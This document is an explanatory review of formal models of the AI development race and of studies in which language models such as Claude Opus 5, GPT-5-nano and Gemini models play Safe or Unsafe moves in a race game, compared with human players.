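# How language models reason when they play decision makers in an AI development race

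## Background: AI races, simple games and models that play roles

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fitting replies to the text it receives. Because a model can write in almost any role, researchers have begun asking models to play companies and states competing to build advanced AI. They record whether the models choose speed or safety, and whether they cooperate with rivals or exploit them.

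People call AI development a race because the first developer to build a powerful system expects a large reward, in profit or military strength. Safety work takes time and staff that could have gone into speed, and a bad enough failure would harm everyone, including careful developers. The problem would be smaller without any one of these conditions. A developer could wait if there were no reward for coming first, and it would not have to choose between safety and speed if safety work took no time or staff. If harm fell only on careless developers, each would have its own reason to be careful.

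The developers describe their position in much the same way. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". On 12 September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The people who must decide whether to slow down can consult language models, so it matters how the models reason about the decision.

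### Two formal models of the race

A formal model is a set of equations describing how players behave, not a language model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report with a journal version published in 2016, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability level, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

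The model's Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that slightly reduces its safety becomes more likely to win, but its victory becomes more likely to end in disaster. The two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them and µ is the highest capability a team can draw. If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 1, the safety level is one half and the race ends in disaster half the time. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears. With five teams at full enmity, the race ends in disaster four times out of five.

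When the same two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a team that knows it is weak, or that sees a rival close behind, has a reason to gamble. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

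In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level), while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. A firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI until the market passes a critical size, after which firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. They do so because, as Dziuda explained in an article from her school, UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

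Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both conclude that a prize for coming first reduces safety, and that races with more competitors are usually more dangerous. They differ on the exceptions and on what might help. Armstrong and colleagues focus on changing hostility and information, and find that a larger field is safer under some conditions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues focus on market structure. In a market with few firms, more resources per firm can increase safety, but beyond the critical size the same resources add to the danger. They also allow for a firm that races towards something it expects to regret. The older formal model excludes this possibility because it assumes that some team always builds the AI, and only which team does so can vary.

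Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the firms in these two formal models decide once and for all, whereas real developers watch their rivals and adjust. In their own formal model, firms can change speed at any moment, and mutual restraint can then hold if the danger is great enough.

### A little game theory

An example with two AI companies, A and B, can explain most of the vocabulary. Each company can take its time over safety or rush. Taking time is usually called cooperation, and rushing is called defection.

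A **payoff** is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, such as the profit A makes if it launches first. A **dominant move** gives a player a higher payoff than the alternative, whatever the other side does. Rushing is dominant for A if A earns more by rushing, whether B rushes or takes its time. Three games recur in the research, and they differ only in how the players rank the four possible outcomes.

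- In a **Prisoner's Dilemma**, A and B each gain by rushing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither rushed.
- In a **Stag Hunt**, A is happy to take its time as long as B does too, and rushes only if it expects B to rush.
- In **Chicken**, A and B each threaten to launch an untested system, and each would sooner back down than see both systems launched.

The table ranks the outcomes for company A, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). B's ranking is the mirror image.

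| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take their time | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A rushes, B takes its time | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A takes its time, B rushes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both rush | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The AI race is commonly described as a Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes this with a short calculation. In it, nobody building the technology has a value of 0, winning has a value of W, catastrophe has a value of −D, and p is the chance that the winner's AI causes the catastrophe. Building while the other side holds off is then worth (1 − p) × W − p × D. While that sum is positive, each side wants to build even if its rival abstains, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Once p exceeds W/(W + D), the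 sum is negative, so a side that trusts its rival to abstain prefers to abstain as well, and the game is a Stag Hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a 10% chance of catastrophe.

That threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, which is a problem for the common argument that a country must build because defeat would be terrible. Fear of defeat still matters in a Stag Hunt because it makes a side rush when it doubts the other, so the author thinks the hard part is verification and assurance. A reader of the post pointed to a different difficulty, which is that rapid success might let an individual leader escape death from old age. A leader who values winning that highly will put the threshold much higher. Whether the race is a Stag Hunt therefore depends on what the players believe and want, and an experimenter who writes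 one fixed set of payoffs into a prompt decides this for the model.

In a **repeated game**, the players face each other over many rounds and can respond to what happened before. For example, A might rush this quarter because B rushed last quarter. In **self-play**, copies of one model play every role, in this case both A and B. A cautious model then meets only opponents as cautious as itself, which can make its results look better than they would against less cautious opponents.

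### How a model comes to play a company

A language model only takes in and produces text, so separate software has to run the game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models play companies in an AI race, and their procedure illustrates the general method. Each turn, the software sends every player a prompt with the round number, the race's risk level, the publicly known state of play and the previous round's moves. The prompt may also include a persona, a sentence about what kind of decision maker the model is. A parser, a small program that searches the model's reply for one of the allowed moves, passes the move to the game engine. All moves stay hidden until every player has answered, which makes them simultaneous. The engine then calculates progress, payoffs and risk, checks whether the race is over, and puts the new state into the next prompt.

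In an invented example of a turn, the model plays the head of Company A. According to the prompt, three rounds have passed, A has advanced 3.5 steps and its rival 4, and the rival chose the fast option last time. The model must answer either "Safe" or "Unsafe". It writes a paragraph about the danger of falling behind and ends with "Unsafe". Only that last word affects the game. Researchers save the paragraph, which they call a reasoning trace, and study it separately.

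Errors can occur at each step. If the parser finds no legal move, the software has to substitute one, and the substitute changes every later round, so Pham and colleagues treat the whole race as contaminated. Even a legal move doesn't prove that the model followed the game. They tested models on the rules before interpreting their play, and found that a model could recall the rules well but track the state poorly and miscalculate expected payoffs. A choice that looks like bold strategy may therefore result from a mistake about who is ahead.

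### One-off dilemmas, repeated games and wargames

In a **one-off dilemma**, the model reads a situation and makes a single choice. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 such dilemmas, based on a catalogue of AI risks and drafted by another model. It treats races for capability as Prisoner's Dilemmas, brinkmanship as Chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. One prompt is written in the voice of a defence minister who must commit to verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead, while a rival state faces the same decision. The format lets researchers study many situations with little effort, and since every outcome has a payoff, they can identify which choice is socially optimal, meaning best for all players taken together. But because there is no second round, it cannot show how a model treats a rival that has just betrayed it, or whether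 the threat of retaliation would make the model hold back.

Studying retaliation and trust requires a **repeated game with fixed rules**. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides the main example, a race game in which two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development each round. Unsafe development is faster but adds to the risk that a winner loses everything. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the game with pairs of human participants, and Pham and colleagues gave the same game to models, so people and models can be compared move by move. The game is very simple, and a company in it cannot publish a warning, merge with its rival or ask a government for common rules. The designers also chose the payoffs, so a high rate of Unsafe moves may be a sensible response to those payoffs and provide little evidence about any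 real market.

An **open-ended wargame** drops most of these limits. Players take the roles of companies, governments or armed forces in an unfolding scenario. They write their moves in their own words or pick from a long menu, and a referee, who may be a person, a program or another model, decides what happens next. This format lets a model offer a treaty, bluff or attack a data centre, so it can reveal moves nobody thought to list. It is also the hardest to interpret, because there is usually no payoff table to show which move was best, two runs from the same start can turn out very differently, and the outcome depends on the referee's judgement as well as the players' choices. A wargame can establish that a model is capable of a move in a particular setting, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would make that move elsewhere.

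### Playing, advising and predicting

A researcher can present the same race to a model in different ways. They can ask the model to play ("You run Company A; choose your move"), to give advice ("I run Company A; what should I do?"), or to predict what people did ("Two hundred people played this game; how many chose Unsafe?"). Readers often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Most commonly, they treat a simulation in which models play recklessly as a forecast that companies will be reckless, or as a warning that a chatbot would urge an executive to race.

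A model's answers can reasonably differ depending on whether it is playing a role, giving advice or predicting what people will do. A model that acts ruthlessly when playing a ruthless executive may only be following its instructions, and could still advise a real executive to be careful. Advice also has to fit the interests of the person asking, whereas a game prompt replaces those interests with a score. A prediction is correct if it matches what people do, even when they play badly.

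Some evidence shows that how a model plays can differ from what it predicts. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work on repeated games in which a model could predict its opponent's pattern without immediately acting on the prediction. When researchers asked for the prediction before the move, coordination and scores could improve. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares models with people as judges of 121 games, without having the models play them. The researchers could instruct o3, an OpenAI model of that year, to approach the theoretically best answers, but found it harder to make the newer GPT-5 imitate a human novice. Those models are now old, and judging a game is a narrower task than forecasting a race between companies. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model that is skilled at a game also knows how ordinary people play it, and the model's own moves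 are an even poorer guide to human play. Researchers who want to learn what people would do therefore need human players for comparison, and they have to ask a model for its advice directly instead of inferring it from the model's moves.

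## The race game: rules, arithmetic and how people play it

Fernández Domingos and Han adapted the race game from a formal model that Han, Pereira and colleagues published in 2020 as *To Regulate or Not*. The rules are short, but without working out their consequences it is hard to tell whether a player who keeps choosing Unsafe is reckless, sensible or confused.

### The rules

Two players each run a company. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move takes a company 1 step forward and an Unsafe move takes it 1.5 steps. Each round also pays the player a small sum:

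| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) explains where such numbers come from. The companies share a market, worth 4 per round in the race game, in proportion to their speed, and a company that plays Safe pays 1 for precautions. Two companies at the same speed take 2 each, or 1 each after costs if both play Safe. If only one plays Unsafe, it takes 2.4 and its rival takes 1.6, or 0.6 after costs.

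Playing Unsafe therefore earns a player more in any single round, whatever the rival does. Game theorists would call a single round Deadlock rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because two Unsafe players earn 2 each and two Safe players earn only 1 each. Any reason to play Safe has to come from how the race ends.

A race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of stopping, so the average length is nine rounds. The company with the most steps wins a prize of 100, and tied companies get 50 each. Each winner, including a tied one, risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings, including round payments. The chance of a setback is the risk cap multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe. At the 60% cap, for example, a winner that played Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20% chance of losing everything. The loser keeps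 its round payments however often it played Unsafe.

Both companies play the same number of rounds, and only an Unsafe move brings the extra half step, so a company that falls behind has always played Safe more often than its rival. A company that always plays Safe can tie but never win outright.

### A nine-round race in numbers

The table gives one player's expected payoff, meaning its average over many repetitions, in a race of nine rounds.

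| Player's moves | Rival's moves | Before setback risk | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 68 | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 121.6 | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 110.4 | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

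Two players who always play Safe each collect nine payments of 1 and half the prize, for a total of 59. Two who always play Unsafe each collect nine payments of 2 and half the prize, for a total of 68, and then face the full risk cap. At the 10% cap, they keep 90% of that, or 61.2. A player who always plays Unsafe against a rival who always plays Safe collects nine payments of 2.4 and the whole prize, for a total of 121.6 before accounting for risk.

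At the 10% cap, both players do better when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe (61.2 against 59), so choosing Unsafe throughout the race is good play. Mutual restraint is better only when the cap exceeds about 13%, because the expected loss from setbacks then outweighs the higher round payments.

At the 60% cap, a player whose rival always plays Safe earns more by always playing Safe (59) than by always playing Unsafe (48.6). If the rival always plays Unsafe, the player earns 27.2 by doing the same and only 5.4 by staying Safe. This is the Stag Hunt ranking, so whether to stay Safe depends on how much the player trusts the rival to do so too. The ranking is the same at the 90% cap, but there a Safe player facing an Unsafe rival earns only slightly less than it would by playing Unsafe (5.4 against 6.8). If players had to commit to one move for the whole race, the game would be a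 Prisoner's Dilemma only at caps between about 13% and 51%, and none of the experiment's three caps is in that range.

At the 60% cap, a player who doubts the rival may still race. Suppose the player thinks the rival is equally likely to always play Safe or always play Unsafe. Always playing Unsafe then earns 37.9 on average, compared with 32.2 for always playing Safe. At the 90% cap, under the same belief, always playing Safe still earns 32.2, but always playing Unsafe earns only 9.5.

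Players can also change their move from round to round, so they can play Unsafe just once, which is more tempting than playing it every round. If the rival never answers, that one move gives the player a half-step lead and the whole prize. With one Unsafe move in nine, the chance of a setback is 10% even at the 90% cap, and the player expects about 99 while the careful rival ends up with 8.6. If the rival answers with one Unsafe move in the next round, the two are level again, and the first player expects 54 at the 90% cap, less than the 59 it gave up. At the higher caps, a player's reason to hold back therefore depends on how the rival would reply.

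The threat of retaliation does not fully deter Unsafe play, because a rival cannot respond to a move made in the last round, and any round from the fifth on may be the last. If a rival opens with Safe and then copies the other player's previous move, a player can stay Safe for four rounds, play Unsafe in the fifth and then return to Safe. There is a one in five chance that the race ends before the rival can respond. Averaged over all possible race lengths, this strategy earns about 61 at the 90% cap, slightly more than the 59 from always playing Safe. Even in the most dangerous version of the race, then, a player who works out the payoffs has some reason to play Unsafe once.

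### Four strategies, and which of them spreads

Fernández Domingos and Han also ask which habits of play would spread if players copied those who earned more. This is an evolutionary analysis, and nobody in it has to reason about the game. In a simulated population of 100, a player compares its payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with a probability that rises with the difference. Now and then a player switches at random. Four strategies compete:

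- **Always Safe** plays Safe in every round.
- **Always Unsafe** plays Unsafe in every round.
- **Conditionally Safe** opens with Safe, then copies the rival's last move.
- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe** opens with Unsafe, then copies the rival's last move.

Always Unsafe dominates when the cap is below about 20%. Between roughly 20% and 60%, the population settles on Conditionally Antisocial Safe, and above roughly 60% it settles on Conditionally Safe. Always Safe does not win at any of the three tested caps, because a rival can open with one Unsafe move, then copy the Always Safe player's moves for the rest of the race and take the prize by half a step.

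The change near 60% comes from games between an Unsafe opener and a Conditionally Safe player. Each copies the other's previous move, so they take turns playing Unsafe, and the opener finishes ahead whenever the number of rounds is odd. At the 60% cap, the opener earns about 62 on average, slightly more than the 59 that two Conditionally Safe players earn together. At the 90% cap, the opener earns only about 47, and the aggressive opening dies out.

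Conditionally Safe also does surprisingly well against Always Unsafe at the 90% cap. It falls half a step behind in the first round, plays Unsafe from then on, and loses. Because losers are exempt from the risk of a setback, it keeps 16.6 in a nine-round race, while the winner's expected payoff is 11.8. The exemption therefore makes it safer to come second on purpose.

Despite the strategy's name, two Conditionally Antisocial Safe players both open with Unsafe and then copy each other's Unsafe moves to the end. This is why the Unsafe rate predicted by Pham and colleagues barely changes between caps of 10% and 60%, from 99.2% to 98.0%, and then drops to 1.9% at 90%. The sharp drop depends on players copying successful strategies fairly reliably. With more random switching and weaker copying, all four strategies survive in some proportion and the predicted change is more gradual. Fernández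 Domingos and Han found that this noisier version fits human play better. Conditionally Safe is the only equilibrium at the 90% cap among the four strategies analysed, but the analysis leaves out a strategy of waiting until the fifth round to play Unsafe.

### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each received £2 for about twenty minutes plus a bonus of up to £5, and the prize of 100 was worth £2. The instructions described the players as companies racing for "technological supremacy" and called the moves SAFE and UNSAFE. Before the race began, 27 people failed a required comprehension test and 87 others ran out of time. The experiment was completed by 340 people. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, made by 338 people in 172 pairs.

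The researchers preregistered two hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often at the 90% cap than at the 60% cap, and they expected a person's general taste for risk to predict Unsafe play. To measure that taste, they had each person pick one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The results supported neither hypothesis. The Unsafe rate was 55.8% at the 60% cap and 56.4% at the 90% cap, and the choice of gamble did not detectably predict how people played the race.

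The researchers then added the 10% cap, where their revised formal model predicted a clearer difference, and the Unsafe rate was 64.0%. The gap of about eight points is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that control for nationality and treat the two members of a pair as connected. The comparison is also weakened because the 10% races ran later than the others and 69% of their players were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% cap and 43% at the 90% cap. The evidence that people responded to the risk cap at all is therefore weak.

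At the 90% cap, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two always-Unsafe players expect to earn about a ninth of what two always-Safe players earn, and the evolutionary analysis predicts almost no Unsafe moves.

To find out what did influence them, Fernández Domingos and Han used exploratory analyses, which look for patterns after the data have been collected. Such patterns are hypotheses for a later experiment to test. The researchers used logistic regression, in which a coefficient measures how much a factor shifts the odds of an Unsafe move.

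The clearest pattern is reciprocity, meaning that players are more likely to play Unsafe if their rival just did. The coefficient is 0.86 (standard error 0.12), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe move by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The effect is smaller in the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline. For a player whose own last move was Safe, the coefficient is 0.28 with those baselines, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance, and 0.64 without them. The higher figure may partly reflect pairs in which both people like to play Unsafe, which would look like copying. But two people who copy each other also end up playing alike, so the baselines may absorb some of the reciprocity and make the lower figure an underestimate.

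The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It supports a narrower claim, that players who are behind are somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe when both players have just chosen Safe. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.30 in that situation, so being one step behind raises the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. After a player's own Unsafe move, the coefficient is about +0.17, so players who are ahead are slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that estimates a single effect of position for all situations, the coefficient is +0.11, which is in the opposite direction to the title and not significant at the usual level.

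A player's first move also had a modest association with later ones. Players who opened with Unsafe had odds of playing it later that were again about a third higher (coefficient 0.29), but the coefficient falls to 0.21 and is no longer statistically significant at the conventional level once the regression includes the last moves and the position. Together, these factors explain little of the variation between decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so the coefficients describe associations and do not isolate causes.

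When Pham and colleagues reanalysed the same data with other methods, the rival's last move was again the main predictor, with 48% of the total weight in their statistical model. They also sorted the players into four rough types. About half started aggressively and then tended to reciprocate, and 39% started cautiously. The rest were split equally between players who raced to catch up and players who stuck to their previous move. The boundaries between the types are blurred. Individual Unsafe rates cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100% at every cap, so the average of a little over one half describes few players, and a language model that matches it does not necessarily play the way people do.

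Pham and colleagues also report that human winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The direction of that gap follows from the rules, because the winner is whoever played Unsafe more. Players who chose their moves by coin toss would show a gap in the same direction, so it is not evidence that people, or models that show the same gap, were trying to win the race.

### What the game leaves out

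The most important omission from the race game is harm to outsiders. After a setback, the winner loses its own earnings and nobody else is affected. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much this matters. In its formal model, each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, because a catastrophe at any lab also destroys its rivals' stakes. In the main scenario, three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

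Those inputs are assumptions from a scenario, not estimates of the real danger, but Gan's breakdown of the gap is useful. The contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, and the shared danger explains the rest. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. So a game with a prize but no shared danger would capture roughly half of the problem. The race game also leaves out the moral part, because it has no bystanders to protect. A person or language model that plays Unsafe at the 10% cap may be entirely unwilling to gamble with other people's lives.

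The players also cannot talk. They see each other's moves and earnings, but they can't propose a truce or explain that an Unsafe move was a one-off. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review of research on shared resources, found that communication generally increases cooperation, even when it is anonymous. It works best when it helps people recognise their common problem and agree on a solution. Speech helps more than written messages, and larger groups benefit more than small ones, so a chat window between two players might have a limited effect. Still, the human Unsafe rate comes from people who could signal their intentions only through their moves. A short conversation could plausibly change the result at the 60% cap, where the outcome depends on trust.

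The game also has no regulator, although it grew out of research that was mainly about regulation. *To Regulate or Not* concludes that rules are needed only under some conditions. According to its formulas, in a short race where Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, private and common interests conflict when the setback risk is between 33% and 78%. Below that range, taking the risk is better for everyone, and above it safe behaviour spreads without regulation. The lower limit is higher than the race game's 13% because two fast companies reach the prize sooner in the older model. In the race game, chance determines the length of the race, so it doesn't end sooner when both companies develop fast.

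*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explored punishment in which players can slow down a rival who has been Unsafe but lose some of their own speed by doing so. Punishing every Unsafe move also discourages risks that are worth taking, so Han, Lenaerts and colleagues let players agree before the race to stay Safe. The agreement holds only if both accept it, and the partner or an outside institution can slow down a player who breaks it. Players who decline may take risks without penalty. In the researchers' calculations, these agreements reduced Unsafe play in the conflict range more than punishment alone did, while still allowing risk-taking where the danger was low.

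The escape depends on a penalty for breaking the promise. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's formal model, it does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

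## Speed or safety: what models choose in the race game

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues published results from seven language models playing the race game: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI; Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google; and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. The nano and Flash-Lite models are the small, cheap members of their families. The models faced the same payoffs, risk caps and random ending as the human players had. In the runs described here, the prompt contained no persona.

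Each model played 30 races against itself, ten at each risk cap, with both sides moving simultaneously. This gave 60 trajectories per model. People had played for money, but the models had nothing comparable at stake.

In the first five rounds, which every race reaches, people played Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Sonnet 5, 33% for Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The Gemini models played it much more often than people did, from 73% for Gemini 3 Flash to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Under the same rules, the seven models' rates differed by as much as 66 percentage points, while people's average differed by only about eight points between the lowest risk cap and the other two.

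### How the models responded to risk

The averages combine races at all three caps. The table breaks them down by cap for five of the models. The human rates exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
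| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

GPT-5-nano is cautious at every cap. Its three rates differ by at most three points, too little to be meaningful with ten races per cap. The Gemini models play Unsafe most of the time, but less often as the danger rises. GPT-5.4-nano plays Unsafe about half the time at every cap, which is the closest to the human average but also close to the rate that random choice would give.

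Opus 5 played Unsafe on essentially every decision at the 10% cap and on essentially none at high risk. Its overall Unsafe rate was 33%, so it must have played Unsafe rarely, if at all, at the 60% cap. It therefore probably switches from Unsafe to Safe at a cap between 10% and 60%.

Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data from the five language models in the table, and it fit much better when each language model could have its own response to risk. The language models therefore differ in how strongly they respond to the risk cap, as well as in how much risk they take overall.

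### What the three policies earn

Opus 5 switches from Unsafe to Safe where two players making identical moves would earn the most by switching. Over a nine-round race, such a pair does best by always playing Unsafe at the 10% cap (61.2 each) and always playing Safe at the other two caps (59 each). The evolutionary analysis predicts a later switch, above the 60% cap. Opus 5 follows the pair's joint interest more closely than this prediction, and it loses no payoff by doing so when it plays against a copy of itself.

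The Gemini models play more safely as the danger rises, but not by nearly enough. Their play is sensible at the 10% cap and defensible at 60%, where Fernández Domingos and Han found that the only equilibria among their four strategies open with Unsafe. It is no longer defensible at 90%, because a player unsure of its rival does far better by staying Safe, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still played Unsafe on 70% of its moves.

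GPT-5-nano's caution, which stays about the same across risk caps, is harder to judge. At the 10% cap, it gives up a little income it could have had at small risk. At the 90% cap, it still makes one or two Unsafe moves, even though each one in a nine-round race adds ten percentage points to a winner's chance of losing everything.

A rough calculation shows how much these habits matter. It assumes that the game lasts nine rounds, that each copy of GPT-5-nano or Gemini 3 Flash plays Unsafe at random at the rate reported for that cap, and that Opus 5 always plays Unsafe at the 10% cap and always Safe at the others.

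| Model | Payoff at 10%, 60% and 90% caps | Winner's chance of a setback |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 61, 59, 59 | 10%, 0%, 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 59, 53, 50 | 2%, 13%, 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61, 36, 30 | 10%, 48%, 57% |

Across the three caps, a winning copy of GPT-5-nano faces an average setback risk of about 11%, compared with about 3% for Opus 5, even though Opus 5 plays Unsafe roughly twice as often. How often a model plays Unsafe is therefore a poor measure of its safety. The timing of those moves matters more, and by that standard Opus 5 has the best claim to being safe under this game's rules.

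At the 10% cap, Opus 5 accepts a one in ten chance of a setback for about two extra points. That is a reasonable gamble when only its own score is at stake, but it would be a terrible one if a setback harmed the public. In that case, GPT-5-nano's habit of mostly staying Safe would look much better.

### What self-play hides

Opus 5's record at the higher caps fits two of the four strategies equally well: always playing Safe, and opening with Safe and then copying the rival. Against a copy of itself, a player using either strategy plays Safe every round, because neither side ever plays Unsafe first. The strategies differ only against a rival that plays Unsafe, which can exploit a player who always plays Safe but faces retaliation from one who copies its moves.

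Opus 5's play at the 10% cap is ambiguous in the same way. Always playing Unsafe and opening with Unsafe before copying the rival produce identical races in self-play, so more self-play races can't show which strategy Opus 5 is using. Telling them apart requires a rival that doesn't always play Unsafe.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used such rivals in a different game. Six players each hold 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's remaining units, with a probability set by the researchers. The group does best by contributing nothing if that probability is below one half, and by contributing exactly 120 in total if it is above, which takes 20 units from each player if they contribute equally.

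In self-play, four of the five models tested contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and a contribution could only lose them money. Varying the risk showed that the models were mostly following a fixed habit, which would have looked like careful cooperation in the high-risk games alone. Strong aversion to risk could explain part of why they contributed similar amounts at every positive risk level.

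The researchers then seated one model with five scripted players who always contributed 0, always contributed 2, always contributed 4, or copied the group. The models played 186 of 1,000 games perfectly, and in all of those the best play was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway. They did respond to their partners, however. In games with fixed-amount partners, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for four of the models, while the level of risk explained very little.

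Mixing models also led to failures where self-play had succeeded. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six players, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The failures usually occurred because Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in the last round.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite behaved very differently in the two experiments. In the race game it played Unsafe on 63% to 84% of its moves and responded to the risk cap. In the shared-pool game almost every copy contributed exactly its equal share at every level of risk. This may be because a target of 120 with six players and ten rounds suggests an obvious fair contribution, whereas a race suggests going fast. The model's Unsafe rate is therefore better read as a description of how it plays this race than as a measure of how reckless it is in general.

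### Why people's races are more varied

Two players can have the same Unsafe rate even if one plays Unsafe for three rounds and then stops, while the other waits to see what its rival does. To compare the order of moves as well as their number, Pham and colleagues described the first five rounds of each trajectory by the player's move, the rival's move and the gap between the two players at the start of each round. They then clustered 420 model trajectories and 340 human ones with a program that finds dense groups of similar trajectories and leaves unusual ones unassigned.

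Most trajectories fell into eleven clusters, while 13% belonged to none. People appeared in all eleven. GPT-5-nano had 95% of its trajectories in three clusters, Sonnet 5 had 93% in two, and Opus 5 had all of them in two. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, with 52% of its trajectories outside any cluster. Since it was also the hardest model to predict from the state of the race, its variety may be closer to noise than to a range of strategies.

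Pham and colleagues describe both clusters that contain Opus 5 as opening with Safe moves on both sides, but they also report that Opus 5 played Unsafe on essentially every decision at the 10% cap. Both can be true only if the model made an exception for the first round, and its 33% average over the first five rounds makes that unlikely.

The same contrast appears when the researchers compare the models with four rough types of human player. About half of the people were aggressive starters and 39% were cautious starters. Almost all (99%) of GPT-5-nano's trajectories resemble the cautious starters. Between 77% and 83% of each Gemini model's trajectories resemble the aggressive starters, and nearly all the rest resemble the players who raced to catch up. Opus 5's trajectories split exactly two to one between cautious and aggressive, as expected from a model that switches with the risk cap.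 GPT-5.4-nano is the only model whose trajectories include all four types, though in different proportions from people.

The researchers also trained a small decision tree to identify which of eight groups (seven models and humans) had played a given trajectory. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It recognised 97% of the trajectories from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only 33% of the human ones, the lowest share for any group. People were hard to recognise because some of them played like each of the models, not because they shared an intermediate style.

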